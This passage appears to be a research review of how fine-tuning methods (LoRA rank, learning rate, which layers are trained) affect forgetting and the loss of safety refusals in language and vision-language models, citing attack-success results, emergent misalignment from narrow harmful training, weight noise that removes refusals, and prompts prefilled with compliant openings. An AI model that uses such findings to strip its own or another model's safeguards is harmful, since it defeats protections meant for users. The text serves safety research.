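The simplest measure of change is the number of trainable parameters, P. For a d by k matrix, P is dk under full fine-tuning and r(d + k) under rank-r LoRA. A developer can calculate P before training starts, so it can't reflect anything that happens during training.

Relative weight change measures how far a matrix has moved compared with its original size:

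δ = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If δ = 0.01, the norm of the change is a hundredth of the norm of the original matrix. Computing δ requires both sets of weights but no test prompts.

Output divergence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token:

D = average over x of Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

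where x is the text so far, the sum runs over every possible next token y, and p and p′ are the original and new models' probabilities. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities.

D depends heavily on the texts used to measure it. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the new model refuses it with probability 0.5. If refusing and answering are treated as the only two outcomes, D for that request is 0.95 log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. If one prompt in a thousand is such a request and the models agree on all the others, the average is only 0.0005. A researcher who measured D on ordinary text could easily overlook the loss of almost half the refusals.

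### A low-rank update with a larger norm

A small example shows why P and δ can disagree. Let W be the 4 by 4 identity matrix, whose norm is √4 = 2.

Suppose full fine-tuning adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry. This update has rank 4, the highest possible, and its norm is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, so δ = 0.1. Suppose LoRA instead adds 0.25 to all 16 entries. This update has rank 1, because it is a column of four halves times a row of four halves. Its norm is √(16 × 0.0625) = 1, so δ = 0.5. LoRA trains 8 numbers here and full fine-tuning trains 16, but the LoRA update is five times as large.

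An update's effect also depends on the input. For the input (½, ½, ½, ½), the LoRA update shifts the output by a vector of length 1, and the full-rank update shifts it by a vector of length 0.1. For (½, ½, −½, −½), the LoRA update has no effect because the positive and negative terms cancel, while the full-rank update again shifts the output by 0.1. If the model represented harmful requests by something like the second input, the larger LoRA update would not change its refusals, but the smaller full-rank update might.

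### Kalajdzievski's curves for forgetting

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) is the best-known attempt to fit a formula to forgetting. Kalajdzievski trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, with adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The two datasets were OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the text of 100 news articles from September 2023, which the model could not have seen before. Each run lasted 260 steps with 32 sequences per step.

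Kalajdzievski defines forgetting as

F = average over x of −log p′(ŷ|x)

where ŷ is the next token that the original model predicts for the text x, here taken from Wikipedia articles. F is close to the output divergence D, except that it starts above zero, since the original model is never completely sure of its own predictions. Comparing the new model with the old one, and not with the correct answers, reveals changes that accuracy hides. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on the ARC science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it agreed with the original model's answer on just 67.2% of them.

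In these runs, forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. For OpenOrca, forgetting increased by about 0.17 for each 0.1 reduction in that loss, and the linear fit explained 94.5% of the variance. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters lets a developer avoid the forgetting that accompanies a given level of performance on the new data.

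Forgetting also followed a formula in P and the number of training steps N, which can be written as

F(P, N) = F_max − c[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

For OpenOrca, the fitted constants are roughly F_max = 0.99, c = 0.0035, a = 388,000, b = 23.6, α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.7. With these constants, forgetting depends only weakly on P, the number of trainable parameters. After 260 steps, the formula gives forgetting of about 0.87 at rank 8 and 0.92 at rank 256, although the rank-256 adapter has 32 times as many parameters. At rank 8, training for 260 steps instead of 65 raises forgetting from about 0.75 to 0.87, so a fourfold increase in steps has more than twice the effect of a 32-fold increase in parameters.

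In an appendix, Kalajdzievski tested the formula in P and N outside the range of the fit by adding full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks 1,000 and 2,500, LoRA on the attention matrices only, training of the top three layers, and IA3, which trains only about 1.1 million parameters. The formula explained 87% of the variance in forgetting across these runs, while the straight line explained only 19%. Training the top three layers and IA3 both caused more forgetting than the line predicted from their loss on the new data. The amount of forgetting at a given performance therefore depends on which weights a developer trains, which weakens the conclusion that forgetting is unavoidable.

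The formula has no term for the learning rate, and its constants differ between the two datasets, so a developer with new data would have to fit it again. It implies that forgetting levels off at F_max in long runs, but Kalajdzievski used only 260 steps, which aren't enough to check that. Stage 2 of LLaVA-1.5 takes about 5,200 steps, 20 times as many. F also measures changes in predictions about encyclopaedia text, so the fit doesn't predict refusals.

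### Refusals after training on news and on instructions

Kalajdzievski tested refusals separately, by reading the answers to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The original model, Llama-2-Chat, refused 32, compared with 24 for the model trained on news and 16 for the one trained on OpenOrca. Llama-2-Chat usually refuses more than this, and it answered none of the plain AdvBench requests in Zong and colleagues' tests. It probably refused fewer here because of the prompts, since each request in the printed examples ends with the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a script".

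The news model answered a quarter of the requests that the original had refused, and the OpenOrca model answered half. Neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the original had answered. Fifty requests is a small sample, but if gains and losses of refusals were equally likely, eight changes would all be losses less than 1% of the time.

This is evidence that LoRA training on harmless text weakens refusal. But Kalajdzievski tested refusals only at rank 8, the lowest in the study, so the result does not show whether safety loss grows with P. The paper does not contain a scaling law for safety loss, although its title and abstract could lead readers to cite it for one.

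The two datasets also rank differently on forgetting and on refusals. For rank 8 and 260 steps, forgetting calculated from the fitted constants is about 0.97 for news and 0.87 for OpenOrca, and the news model lost more accuracy on ARC. The OpenOrca model changed less by both measures, yet it lost twice as many refusals. Kalajdzievski attributes this to OpenOrca training the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Two datasets provide only a counterexample, but it is evidence against using divergence on ordinary text as a substitute for a safety test.

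### Optimiser settings and refusals

The strongest evidence that step size affects safety when the trainable parameters stay the same comes from text models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data results from poor optimiser settings. They started with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat at a learning rate of 0.00002 on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients of several batches before each update. They trained for more epochs where smaller steps slowed learning.

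The fine-tuned model's attack success rate (ASR) on the 520 AdvBench requests, measured by keyword search, was 15.96% with the default settings and 4.62% with the best settings. Its MT-Bench score for ordinary conversation rose from 4.46 to 4.89. When the model was trained on Alpaca, a larger instruction dataset, ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the conversation score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. The number of trainable parameters (P) was the same throughout, so it could not predict these differences in ASR. The number of epochs was also a poor predictor. At a learning rate of 0.00005, ASR stayed high regardless of the number of epochs, while more epochs at a lower rate could still result in a lower ASR.

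The table compares results after training on Dolly with the default settings and with the best settings. The last column shows the score on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | AdvBench ASR, default / best (%) | WildJailbreak ASR, default / best (%) | Harmless prompts, default / best (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 15.96 / 4.62 | 57.50 / 48.85 | 80.48 / 74.76 |
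| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46 / 13.27 | 83.10 / 66.70 | 88.57 / 80.00 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04 / 18.27 | 79.95 / 65.65 | 82.86 / 77.62 |

Part of the improvement seems to come from a greater reluctance to answer prompts of any kind, since all three models did worse on the harmless ones. Llama's ASR on jailbreaks fell by 8.7 points, and its score on harmless prompts fell by 5.7. The other two models improved more clearly at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between the last two columns widened from 5.5 to 13.3 points for Qwen and from 2.9 to 12.0 for Phi.

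The best settings may also look better than they are. If Kim and colleagues chose them by ASR on the same 520 requests, some of the advantage is due to chance. But Llama's drop from 83 unsafe answers to 24 is too large to be mostly due to selection, and the other two models improved even more.

Kim and colleagues also tested LoRA, so their study is one of the few that compare it with full fine-tuning on harmless text using a safety-trained model. LoRA's ASR on AdvBench was 3.72%, far below the 15.96% of default full fine-tuning but less than a percentage point below full fine-tuning with the best settings. Comparing LoRA only with the default would therefore suggest that low rank protects refusals. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to LoRA constraining the norm of the update. But LoRA limits the rank, and a low-rank update can have a large norm, as the 4 by 4 example shows. They don't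 report the adapter's rank, its learning rate or how much it changed the weights.

One of their results conflicts with Kalajdzievski's. Their Llama-2-Chat model had an ASR of zero after training on 15,000 samples from Orca, a dataset of the same kind as OpenOrca, and 0.19% after 50,000. Kalajdzievski's model lost half of its refusals after about 8,000 samples. The compliant openings in Kalajdzievski's prompts could account for this, because a model may refuse a plain request but continue an answer that has already begun. The teams also used different samples, scopes and optimisers, which may also have contributed.

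Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new capability. These limits depend partly on how similar the safety data are to the new data. The two papers can be reconciled, because a smaller trade-off may remain even with good training settings. Those settings removed most of the excess unsafe answers in Llama, but the resulting attack success rate of 4.62% is probably still higher than the original model's.

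### Learning rate in a vision-language model

The learning rate has an even larger effect on skills in a multimodal model. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for about 80,000 steps on multiple-choice questions about the class of an object in ImageNet photographs. They then tested the model on MMMU and VMCBench, two general benchmarks with unfamiliar questions and images. Before training, its accuracy averaged 61.82% on these two benchmarks and was 80.11% on the ImageNet questions.

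| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions (%) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All backbone weights | 0.00001 | 91.56 | −33.64 |
| All backbone weights | 0.000001 | 91.37 | −1.51 |
| LoRA on the backbone | 0.0001 | 91.08 | −2.97 |
| Encoder | 0.00001 | 91.08 | −2.76 |
| Encoder | 0.000001 | 90.96 | +0.49 |
| Projector | 0.00001 | 89.68 | −0.26 |
| Projector | 0.000001 | 86.86 | +0.05 |

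The first two rows have the same scope, data and number of steps. Reducing the learning rate tenfold cut the drop on the general benchmarks from 33.64 points to 1.51 and lowered the score on the new task by 0.19 points. At the higher rate, the model ended at about 28%, close to guessing among four options. LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than training the whole backbone at the lower rate, although it trained far fewer weights. These results are also hard to reconcile with Kalajdzievski's straight line, which implies that models with equal performance on new data should show about the same amount of forgetting.

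A low learning rate did not prevent every kind of forgetting. When Li and colleagues asked the model trained at a rate of 0.000001 other questions about ImageNet photographs, such as an animal's habitat, its accuracy was about 43%, down from 53% before fine-tuning. (One of their tables appears to show a gain of about one point here, but the numbers in that column match a different test, which used familiar questions about unfamiliar images.) They then replaced one of the wrong options with the name of the object in the picture. This lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 43% to 5.55%, while the same change before fine-tuning lowered it from 53% to 42%. The model had learned to pick the object's name whatever the question was. Mixing LLaVA's instruction data into the training in equal parts largely corrected this.

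When the low-rate recipe was repeated on two larger models, general accuracy was unchanged in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell by 3.72 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When LLaVA was trained on five specialised subjects in sequence, from remote sensing to finance, it retained slightly more of every subject with full fine-tuning than with LoRA adapters merged into the weights after each stage.

Li and colleagues tested skills but did not test safety. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a lower learning rate would also help preserve refusals. But if a model can learn at a low learning rate to name the object and ignore the question, it might also learn from visual instruction data to answer every question, including those it should refuse.

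### Encoder, projector, attention and feed-forward weights

Which part of the model a developer trains also matters. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught LLaVA-OneVision 7B five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time from clocks. They repeated this while training different components, using three skill orders for each, and measured forgetting on eight general benchmarks that contain images. In each layer of the backbone, the attention part combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part's "gate" and "up" matrices detect features, and its "down" matrix writes the result back.

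The table gives the average gain on each skill just after training on it, and the change on the general benchmarks after training on all five skills. The parameter counts are in millions and are calculated from the dimensions in the paper.

| Part trained | Trainable weights (millions) | Gain on the new skill (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | 20 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
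| Encoder | 400 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Attention, without its output matrix | 463 | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| Attention, all four matrices | 822 | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up only | 3,802 | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Feed-forward, all three matrices | 5,703 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 6,525 | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Whole model | 6,945 | +29.9 | −27.4 |

Parameter count and forgetting rise together across these rows, with a rank correlation of about 0.74, but there are large exceptions. The attention matrices contain twice as many weights as the encoder, yet training them caused almost no forgetting, while training the encoder caused a 10.8-point loss. Adding the "down" matrices to the gate and up matrices increased the trainable weights by half and multiplied the forgetting by seven.

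Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002 when training the encoder or the projector alone, and 0.000005 for the backbone. The lower rate makes the encoder's forgetting more striking and the projector's low forgetting less so. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where every component had the same rate, training the attention matrices raised general performance by 0.6 points, while training all the feed-forward matrices lowered it by 10.9. In LLaVA-NeXT, training attention alone lowered it by 7.7 points, compared with 35.9 for the whole backbone. In both of these models, training the backbone alone caused more forgetting than training the whole model, even though the whole model has more trainable parameters.

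The depth of the trained layers may also matter. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports severe forgetting in multimodal models when fine-tuning extends to deeper layers of the backbone. Training the same component on different data can also give different results. Training the whole backbone of LLaVA-OneVision on bird identification alone raised accuracy on that task by 40.0 points with no loss on the general benchmarks. Training it on counting alone raised the counting score by 16.3 points but lowered performance on the general benchmarks by 7.7 points.

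Zhu and colleagues didn't test any harmful requests, so their results don't show whether training only the attention matrices preserves refusals. It may not preserve them. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA adapters only to attention matrices, and training still removed nearly every refusal, though they used deliberately harmful data.

### Changes in the output as a predictor

Zhu and colleagues explain most of the forgetting as a shift in what the model tends to output. After training on counting, a model might describe a picture by stating how many things were in it, even though it still recognised them. To measure the shift, they had each model caption 100 images, recorded the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens (such as "3" or "three") at every position, and averaged the results. Across training steps and methods, models with a higher average tended to score lower on the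 general benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84).

Two further results support their explanation. The skills that LLaVA-OneVision seemed to lose after training on counting mostly came back when it trained next on medical questions, with no rehearsal of the lost skills. The weights had presumably not moved back to where they started, so distance from the original would not have predicted the recovery. They also trained the feed-forward matrices with an added penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs:

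L = L_task + λ · KL(old outputs ‖ new outputs)

The penalty kept number tokens rare in captions and preserved most of the general performance, but somewhat weakened the new skills. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence of cause than the correlation, although the penalty probably also reduced how much the weights changed.

Work on reinforcement learning suggests a similar link. Zhu and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues found a correlation between forgetting and the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) attributes the same advantage in multimodal models to the distribution of the training data, since a model's own samples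 are answers to which it already assigns fairly high probability.

A shift in outputs could plausibly also explain lost refusals. Visual instruction data contain almost no answers that begin with "I'm sorry", so training on them may make such openings less probable for every prompt, just as training on counting made numbers more probable. Researchers could test this by repeating the caption measurement on harmful requests, measuring the opening words of refusals instead of number tokens.

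### Size, direction and cause

For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss on a set of refusals, which is high when the model finds them improbable, changes by approximately

gᵀΔ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos φ

where g is the gradient of that loss and φ is the angle between g and Δ. The size of the update, ‖Δ‖, is only one of the factors. A large update at right angles to g has little effect on refusals at first order, and one that points against g makes them more probable.

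Kim and colleagues tried limiting the size and the direction of weight changes separately while training Llama-2-Chat on Dolly. A penalty on size lowered the attack success rate only from 15.96% to 14.42%, while a rule that blocked updates that would increase the loss on safety examples lowered it to 0.58%. Both models had the same conversation score, 3.81, so the second model's greater safety did not come with a greater loss of usefulness. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the rule about direction used safety data, and a stronger penalty on size might have done more.

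*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also finds that the gradients for a new task and for safety tend to conflict, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the safety gradient. Like Hsu and colleagues, *AsFT* uses the difference between weights with and without safety training as a reference direction. Changes to the weights along this direction preserved safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly degraded safety.

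No study has compared P, δ and D as predictors of refusal in the same models. P seems the weakest, because ASR varied by tens of points among models with equal P, in Kim and colleagues' runs and in the audio models trained on different recordings. Kim and colleagues report a positive correlation between weight change (δ) and ASR but give no coefficient. Output divergence (D) has the best record of predicting loss of skills, but when measured on encyclopaedia text it ranked Kalajdzievski's two datasets in the wrong order for their effect on refusals. Divergence measured on harmful requests should be the best predictor of safety loss, though measuring it is almost a safety test itself. It could still warn of safety loss earlier than ASR, since a model that always outputs its most probable token may keep refusing while the probability of a refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.6.

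Kim and colleagues varied the optimiser's hyperparameters and kept the data and scope fixed, so the difference in ASR is good evidence that these settings affect safety. It doesn't establish that the distance the weights move is the reason, because smaller steps also change the path that training takes. In another experiment, they added random noise directly to the weights. Refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly. Changing the weights can therefore remove refusals without any training data.

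They also proposed averaging the weights during training, which cut ASR to 2.70%:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

Here θ is the current weights and θ_avg is their running average, which starts at the original model's weights. With η = 0.25, the value that worked best, the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps. This formula alone can't account for how averaging would keep a model close to the original, and the actual procedure may have been different.

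Merging gives a clearer test. Kim and colleagues mixed the original weights back into a finished model:

W_mix = W + (1 − m)(W′ − W)

Setting m = 0.5 halves the update without changing its direction. The attack success rate (ASR) fell, apparently to below 3%, though the paper's wording is ambiguous, and usefulness stayed fairly steady. Because only the size of the update varied, this is a dose-response relation in the strict sense. It holds along the path between one model and its parent. LoRA and full fine-tuning produce updates in different directions, so the result is no basis for predicting which will cause a greater loss of refusals, even when their updates are equally large.

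## LoRA rank and misalignment in a vision-language model

Kim and colleagues scaled an update down after training, whereas developers who use LoRA limit it beforehand, when they choose the rank. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval trained the vision-language model Gemma 3 4B at six ranks from 8 to 256, keeping the data, number of steps and learning rate the same. The model's answers became more harmful as the rank rose. But the training data consisted of deliberately harmful answers, so at higher ranks the model may have learned that behaviour better without forgetting more of its safety training.

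### Training on stereotyped answers about faces

Google had already trained Gemma 3 to handle images and to be safe, so this experiment, like the one on audio models, concerns a later round of training. Gulati and Raval used two large language models to write about 1,800 questions about photographs of faces, each with a safe answer and a racially stereotyped one. For example, one question is whether a teenager is already involved in street crime. The safe answer is a refusal to infer anything from his appearance, and the harmful one is that a gang recruited him as a child. For the rank comparison, they trained the model on 1,500 samples, all with harmful answers.

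Each run made one pass through the data in batches of four, or 375 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The LoRA adapters covered all linear layers in the vision encoder and the backbone. The paper calls the encoder frozen, but it can only have been the original weights that were frozen, because the adapters change what the encoder computes.

Both test sets were unrelated to the training questions. The multimodal test used 250 ordinary questions about photographs, taken from LLaVA's instruction data. The text-only test used 150 prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Gemma answered each prompt three times, and a judge model, GLM-4.6V, scored every answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (catastrophic misalignment). The reported score takes the highest of the three scores for each prompt and averages them over all prompts. A score of 40 therefore doesn't mean that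 40% of the answers were harmful, and it can't be compared to an attack success rate.

### Scores at different ranks

Gemma's score on the multimodal test rose from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. Its text-only score was still close to the original level at rank 8, at 1.19, but reached 41.19 at rank 128. When Gulati and Raval averaged the three answers instead of taking the worst, the multimodal score at rank 128 dropped to 55.23, but scores still rose with rank and were higher with images than with text alone.

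One of these figures may be wrong. In a separate experiment, Gulati and Raval kept the rank at 128 and varied the share of harmful samples. With 10% harmful data, the multimodal score was 39.12 with a margin of 1.51, the same score and margin they give for rank 8 with 100% harmful data. Two training runs are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both numbers, so someone probably copied one result into the wrong place. The second version of the paper still gives the same numbers for both runs. The appendix repeats the rank comparison with averaged answers but gives no separate figure for the 10% mixture, so it doesn't show which result is correct. The error would matter more for the claim about small amounts of harmful data, because the text-only scores and the averaged scores also support the rank trend.

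The judge may also have counted mistakes in reading the image as misalignment. It was instructed to treat misrepresenting the image as a form of misalignment, and to choose the higher range when in doubt. In one example, the rank-128 model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge gave the response 95. Some of the rise in misalignment scores with rank could therefore come from models that had become worse at reading images. A separate coherence score, which many studies of misalignment use, would have helped to distinguish such errors from misalignment.

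### The flattening and the gap between tests

From rank 8 to rank 128, the multimodal score rises by about 8 points per doubling of the rank. The next doubling, to 256, adds only 0.7 points, less than the margin of error of either score. If this is a dose-response relation, it levels off, and a developer couldn't use it to predict the effect of a higher rank. The adapter may have learned all it could from the data. The test may also have a practical ceiling, since an answer to a question about, for example, a photograph of a zebra can only be so harmful. The text-only scores flattened at a higher rank than the multimodal ones, so the model's behaviour was still changing when the multimodal score had nearly stopped rising.

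Gulati and Raval suggest that more trainable parameters allow better learning. But even the rank-8 adapter has millions of trainable weights, which should be plenty for 1,500 short answers, and it may just have learned more slowly. They set α equal to r, so the factor α/r was 1 at every rank. By the earlier estimate for LoRA's first step, the typical change in an entry of a weight matrix is then proportional to √r, which makes it four times as large at rank 128 as at rank 8. How far each step moved the weights therefore varied with rank, even though the learning rate was fixed. Parameter count is also a poor measure of dose. Training the rank-8 model for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would show whether it could reach the same score.

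The gap between the two tests is even harder to explain with a single dose-response curve. At rank 8, the model scored almost the same as the original Gemma on text but 38 points higher than the original with images. A developer who ran only the text test would have concluded that rank 8 was safe.

This gap seems to come from training rather than from a general weakness with images, since the original Gemma scored close to zero on the multimodal test. Every training sample included a photograph, so the model may have learned to give hostile answers mainly when the prompt includes one. At higher ranks, the behaviour spread to prompts without images. The two tests also use different questions, and many of the photographs presumably show people, which makes the multimodal test closer to the training data. Training on the same harmful answers without the photographs, or testing the same questions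 with and without an image, would show how much of the gap is due to images.

### Learning harmful behaviour and forgetting safe behaviour

A model can become less safe by forgetting safe behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon, or by learning harmful behaviour, such as insulting the people in a photograph when a user asks what they are wearing. These two changes need different tests. A model that had only lost its refusals would still answer harmless questions normally, so it would score near zero on both of Gulati and Raval's tests. High scores on harmless questions are therefore evidence that the model learned harmful behaviour. They don't show whether it also lost refusals, because Gulati and Raval did not test harmful requests.

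A model trained on harmful examples becomes more harmful the better it learns them, even if it forgets nothing. Learning a task better need not make a model less safe when the data are harmless, as they are in most visual instruction tuning. Gulati and Raval don't report how well each model learned to answer questions about faces, so we can't tell from their results whether higher ranks cause more misalignment at the same level of learning.

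Another of their experiments shows that training at a high rank can also make a model safer. They trained the rank-128 model again, by the same procedure, on about 2,000 safe samples from a different dataset, BeaverTails-V, and its multimodal score fell from 70.71 to 40.79. They did not train the original Gemma this way, so the result doesn't show whether safe data at rank 128 would have weakened the safety of a model that was still aligned.

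A cleaner experiment would train the original model on harmless image questions at each rank, then test it on both harmful and harmless requests. The safe answers in the faces dataset would not be ideal training data, because many of them decline to judge the person, so training on them could strengthen refusals. The experiment would also need a model with only the projector trained and a fully fine-tuned one, neither of which Gulati and Raval trained. Their adapters changed both the encoder and the backbone, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from changes to the language model.

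### The ten principal components

Gulati and Raval also examined the activations of the fine-tuned models when they gave misaligned answers. They collected the vector at the last token for each prompt, stacked these vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The share of the variance in the first k components is

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

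In the backbone, about ten components accounted for 60 to 70% of the variance regardless of LoRA rank, although each vector contains thousands of numbers. In the vision encoder, fewer than five accounted for most of it.

If harmful behaviour depends on only a few directions, a small adapter is enough to produce it, just as a rank-1 edit is enough to suppress a single refusal direction. A rank-8 adapter can shift the output of every matrix along eight directions, and each layer has several matrices, so the adapter could easily reach the ten or so directions involved.

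Experiments on text models support this more directly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made a language model broadly misaligned by training a single rank-1 adapter on narrowly harmful data. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of harm makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 adapters on just nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B. A possible reason for the spread is that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

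Gulati and Raval's own figure of 60 to 70% shows that the activations are concentrated in a few directions, but not that those directions carry the misalignment. They computed it only for the fine-tuned models and report no comparison with the original Gemma or with harmless answers. Activations in language models often vary mostly along a few directions, whatever the text. The formula as written also doesn't subtract the average activation first, so the largest component may mostly reflect what all the answers have in common.

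Their steering experiment is more informative because it changes the activations and measures the effect. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, which gave a single direction c, and then removed a multiple of it while the model was answering:

h′ = h − αc

Here α is the steering strength, not the LoRA constant. At layer 20, α = 1.7 lowered the multimodal score from 70.71 to 50.36, and α = −0.5, which adds to the direction, raised it to 79.17. Steering along one direction had a considerable effect, but most of the misalignment remained. At layer 25, increasing α from 1.1 to 1.7 raised the score back up from 55.32 to 69.09. Gulati and Raval attribute this to less coherent answers, which is further evidence that incoherence can raise the judge's score.

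The rank trend is also puzzling under a low-dimensional explanation. If ten directions are enough, scores should have levelled off by about rank 16, but they kept rising up to rank 128. Larger steps at higher ranks would explain this, as would harmful behaviour that needs many small changes across the layers, even if its activations end up in a few directions.

### A rank comparison with the opposite result

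No direct replication of the Gemma experiment appears to have been published in 2026. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found the opposite trend in a comparison on text, reported in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 samples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. They asked it eight general questions, 100 times each, and had a judge model score each answer for misalignment and coherence. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned.

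| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers (%) | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers (%) | Insecure code (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

Misalignment fell as LoRA rank increased and was lowest with full fine-tuning. In the main comparison, 0.34% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 3.41% after rank-32 LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter can't easily learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a general misaligned persona that the model already contains. With more capacity, they suggest, the model can learn the skill without strengthening that persona. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar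 argument and warns that LoRA may carry risks that regular training does not.

The support for this explanation is uneven. The rate of insecure code was the same at ranks 1 and 32, so the claim that higher ranks learned the skill better depends heavily on the rank 64 result. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no such trend and stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Full fine-tuning was not safer with every kind of harmful data either. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice, 22% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers to the general questions were misaligned. The faces dataset is more like the medical advice than the code, because its answers are openly harmful. A model that learns such answers well may become harmful in general, whereas it can learn to write insecure code without changing how it answers other questions. This could explain why the two rank trends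 differ, but nobody seems to have run the same rank comparison on both kinds of data. The scaling may also have differed. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r, which would make the first step about equally large at every rank if α was held constant.

They also tried to separate learning harm from forgetting safety by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations back towards those of the pretrained model, which had no chat or safety training, and how far towards the misaligned persona. They fine-tuned the chat model on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four versions moved back towards the pretrained model to a similar degree relative to their total change (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80). Only LoRA on insecure code moved the model towards the persona.

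The drift towards the pretrained model did not by itself produce misaligned answers to harmless questions. It might still weaken refusals, but Drake and Eberstadt did not test this. The total change was about twice as large with full fine-tuning as with LoRA, even though the cosines were similar.

### Rank and harmless data

LoRA training on harmless data can also reduce refusals. *Skin-Deep* (2026) trained several text models this way and tested them on 50 harmful prompts. With 200 training samples, every model except Gemma-2-9B complied with all 50. Gemma complied with 68% on average, ranging from 48% to 80% across runs. With that much variation, it would be hard to interpret a comparison of ranks based on one run each. Gulati and Raval report a single model per rank, and their error margins seem to reflect variation between prompts rather than between runs.

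*SaLoRA* (2025) trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-Chat's activations to tell safe exchanges from harmful ones, then applied it to versions of the model tuned with LoRA at several ranks. Accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The tuned models may still have encoded the distinction in a different form, because the classifier was trained only on the original model's activations.

No one seems to have published a comparison in which they trained a vision-language model on harmless data at different LoRA ranks and then measured its refusals. The closest evidence comes from models that generate images. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion on harmless data and found that many began to produce unsafe images again. For most of the stronger safety methods, LoRA preserved more safety than full fine-tuning, while the weaker methods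 failed with either. This is compatible with safety loss increasing with the number of trainable parameters, but it doesn't show how safety changes with rank. These models also have no language-model backbone that refuses requests. Their safety training suppresses particular content, such as nudity, and bringing that content back through fine-tuning is a different process from a chat model losing its refusals.
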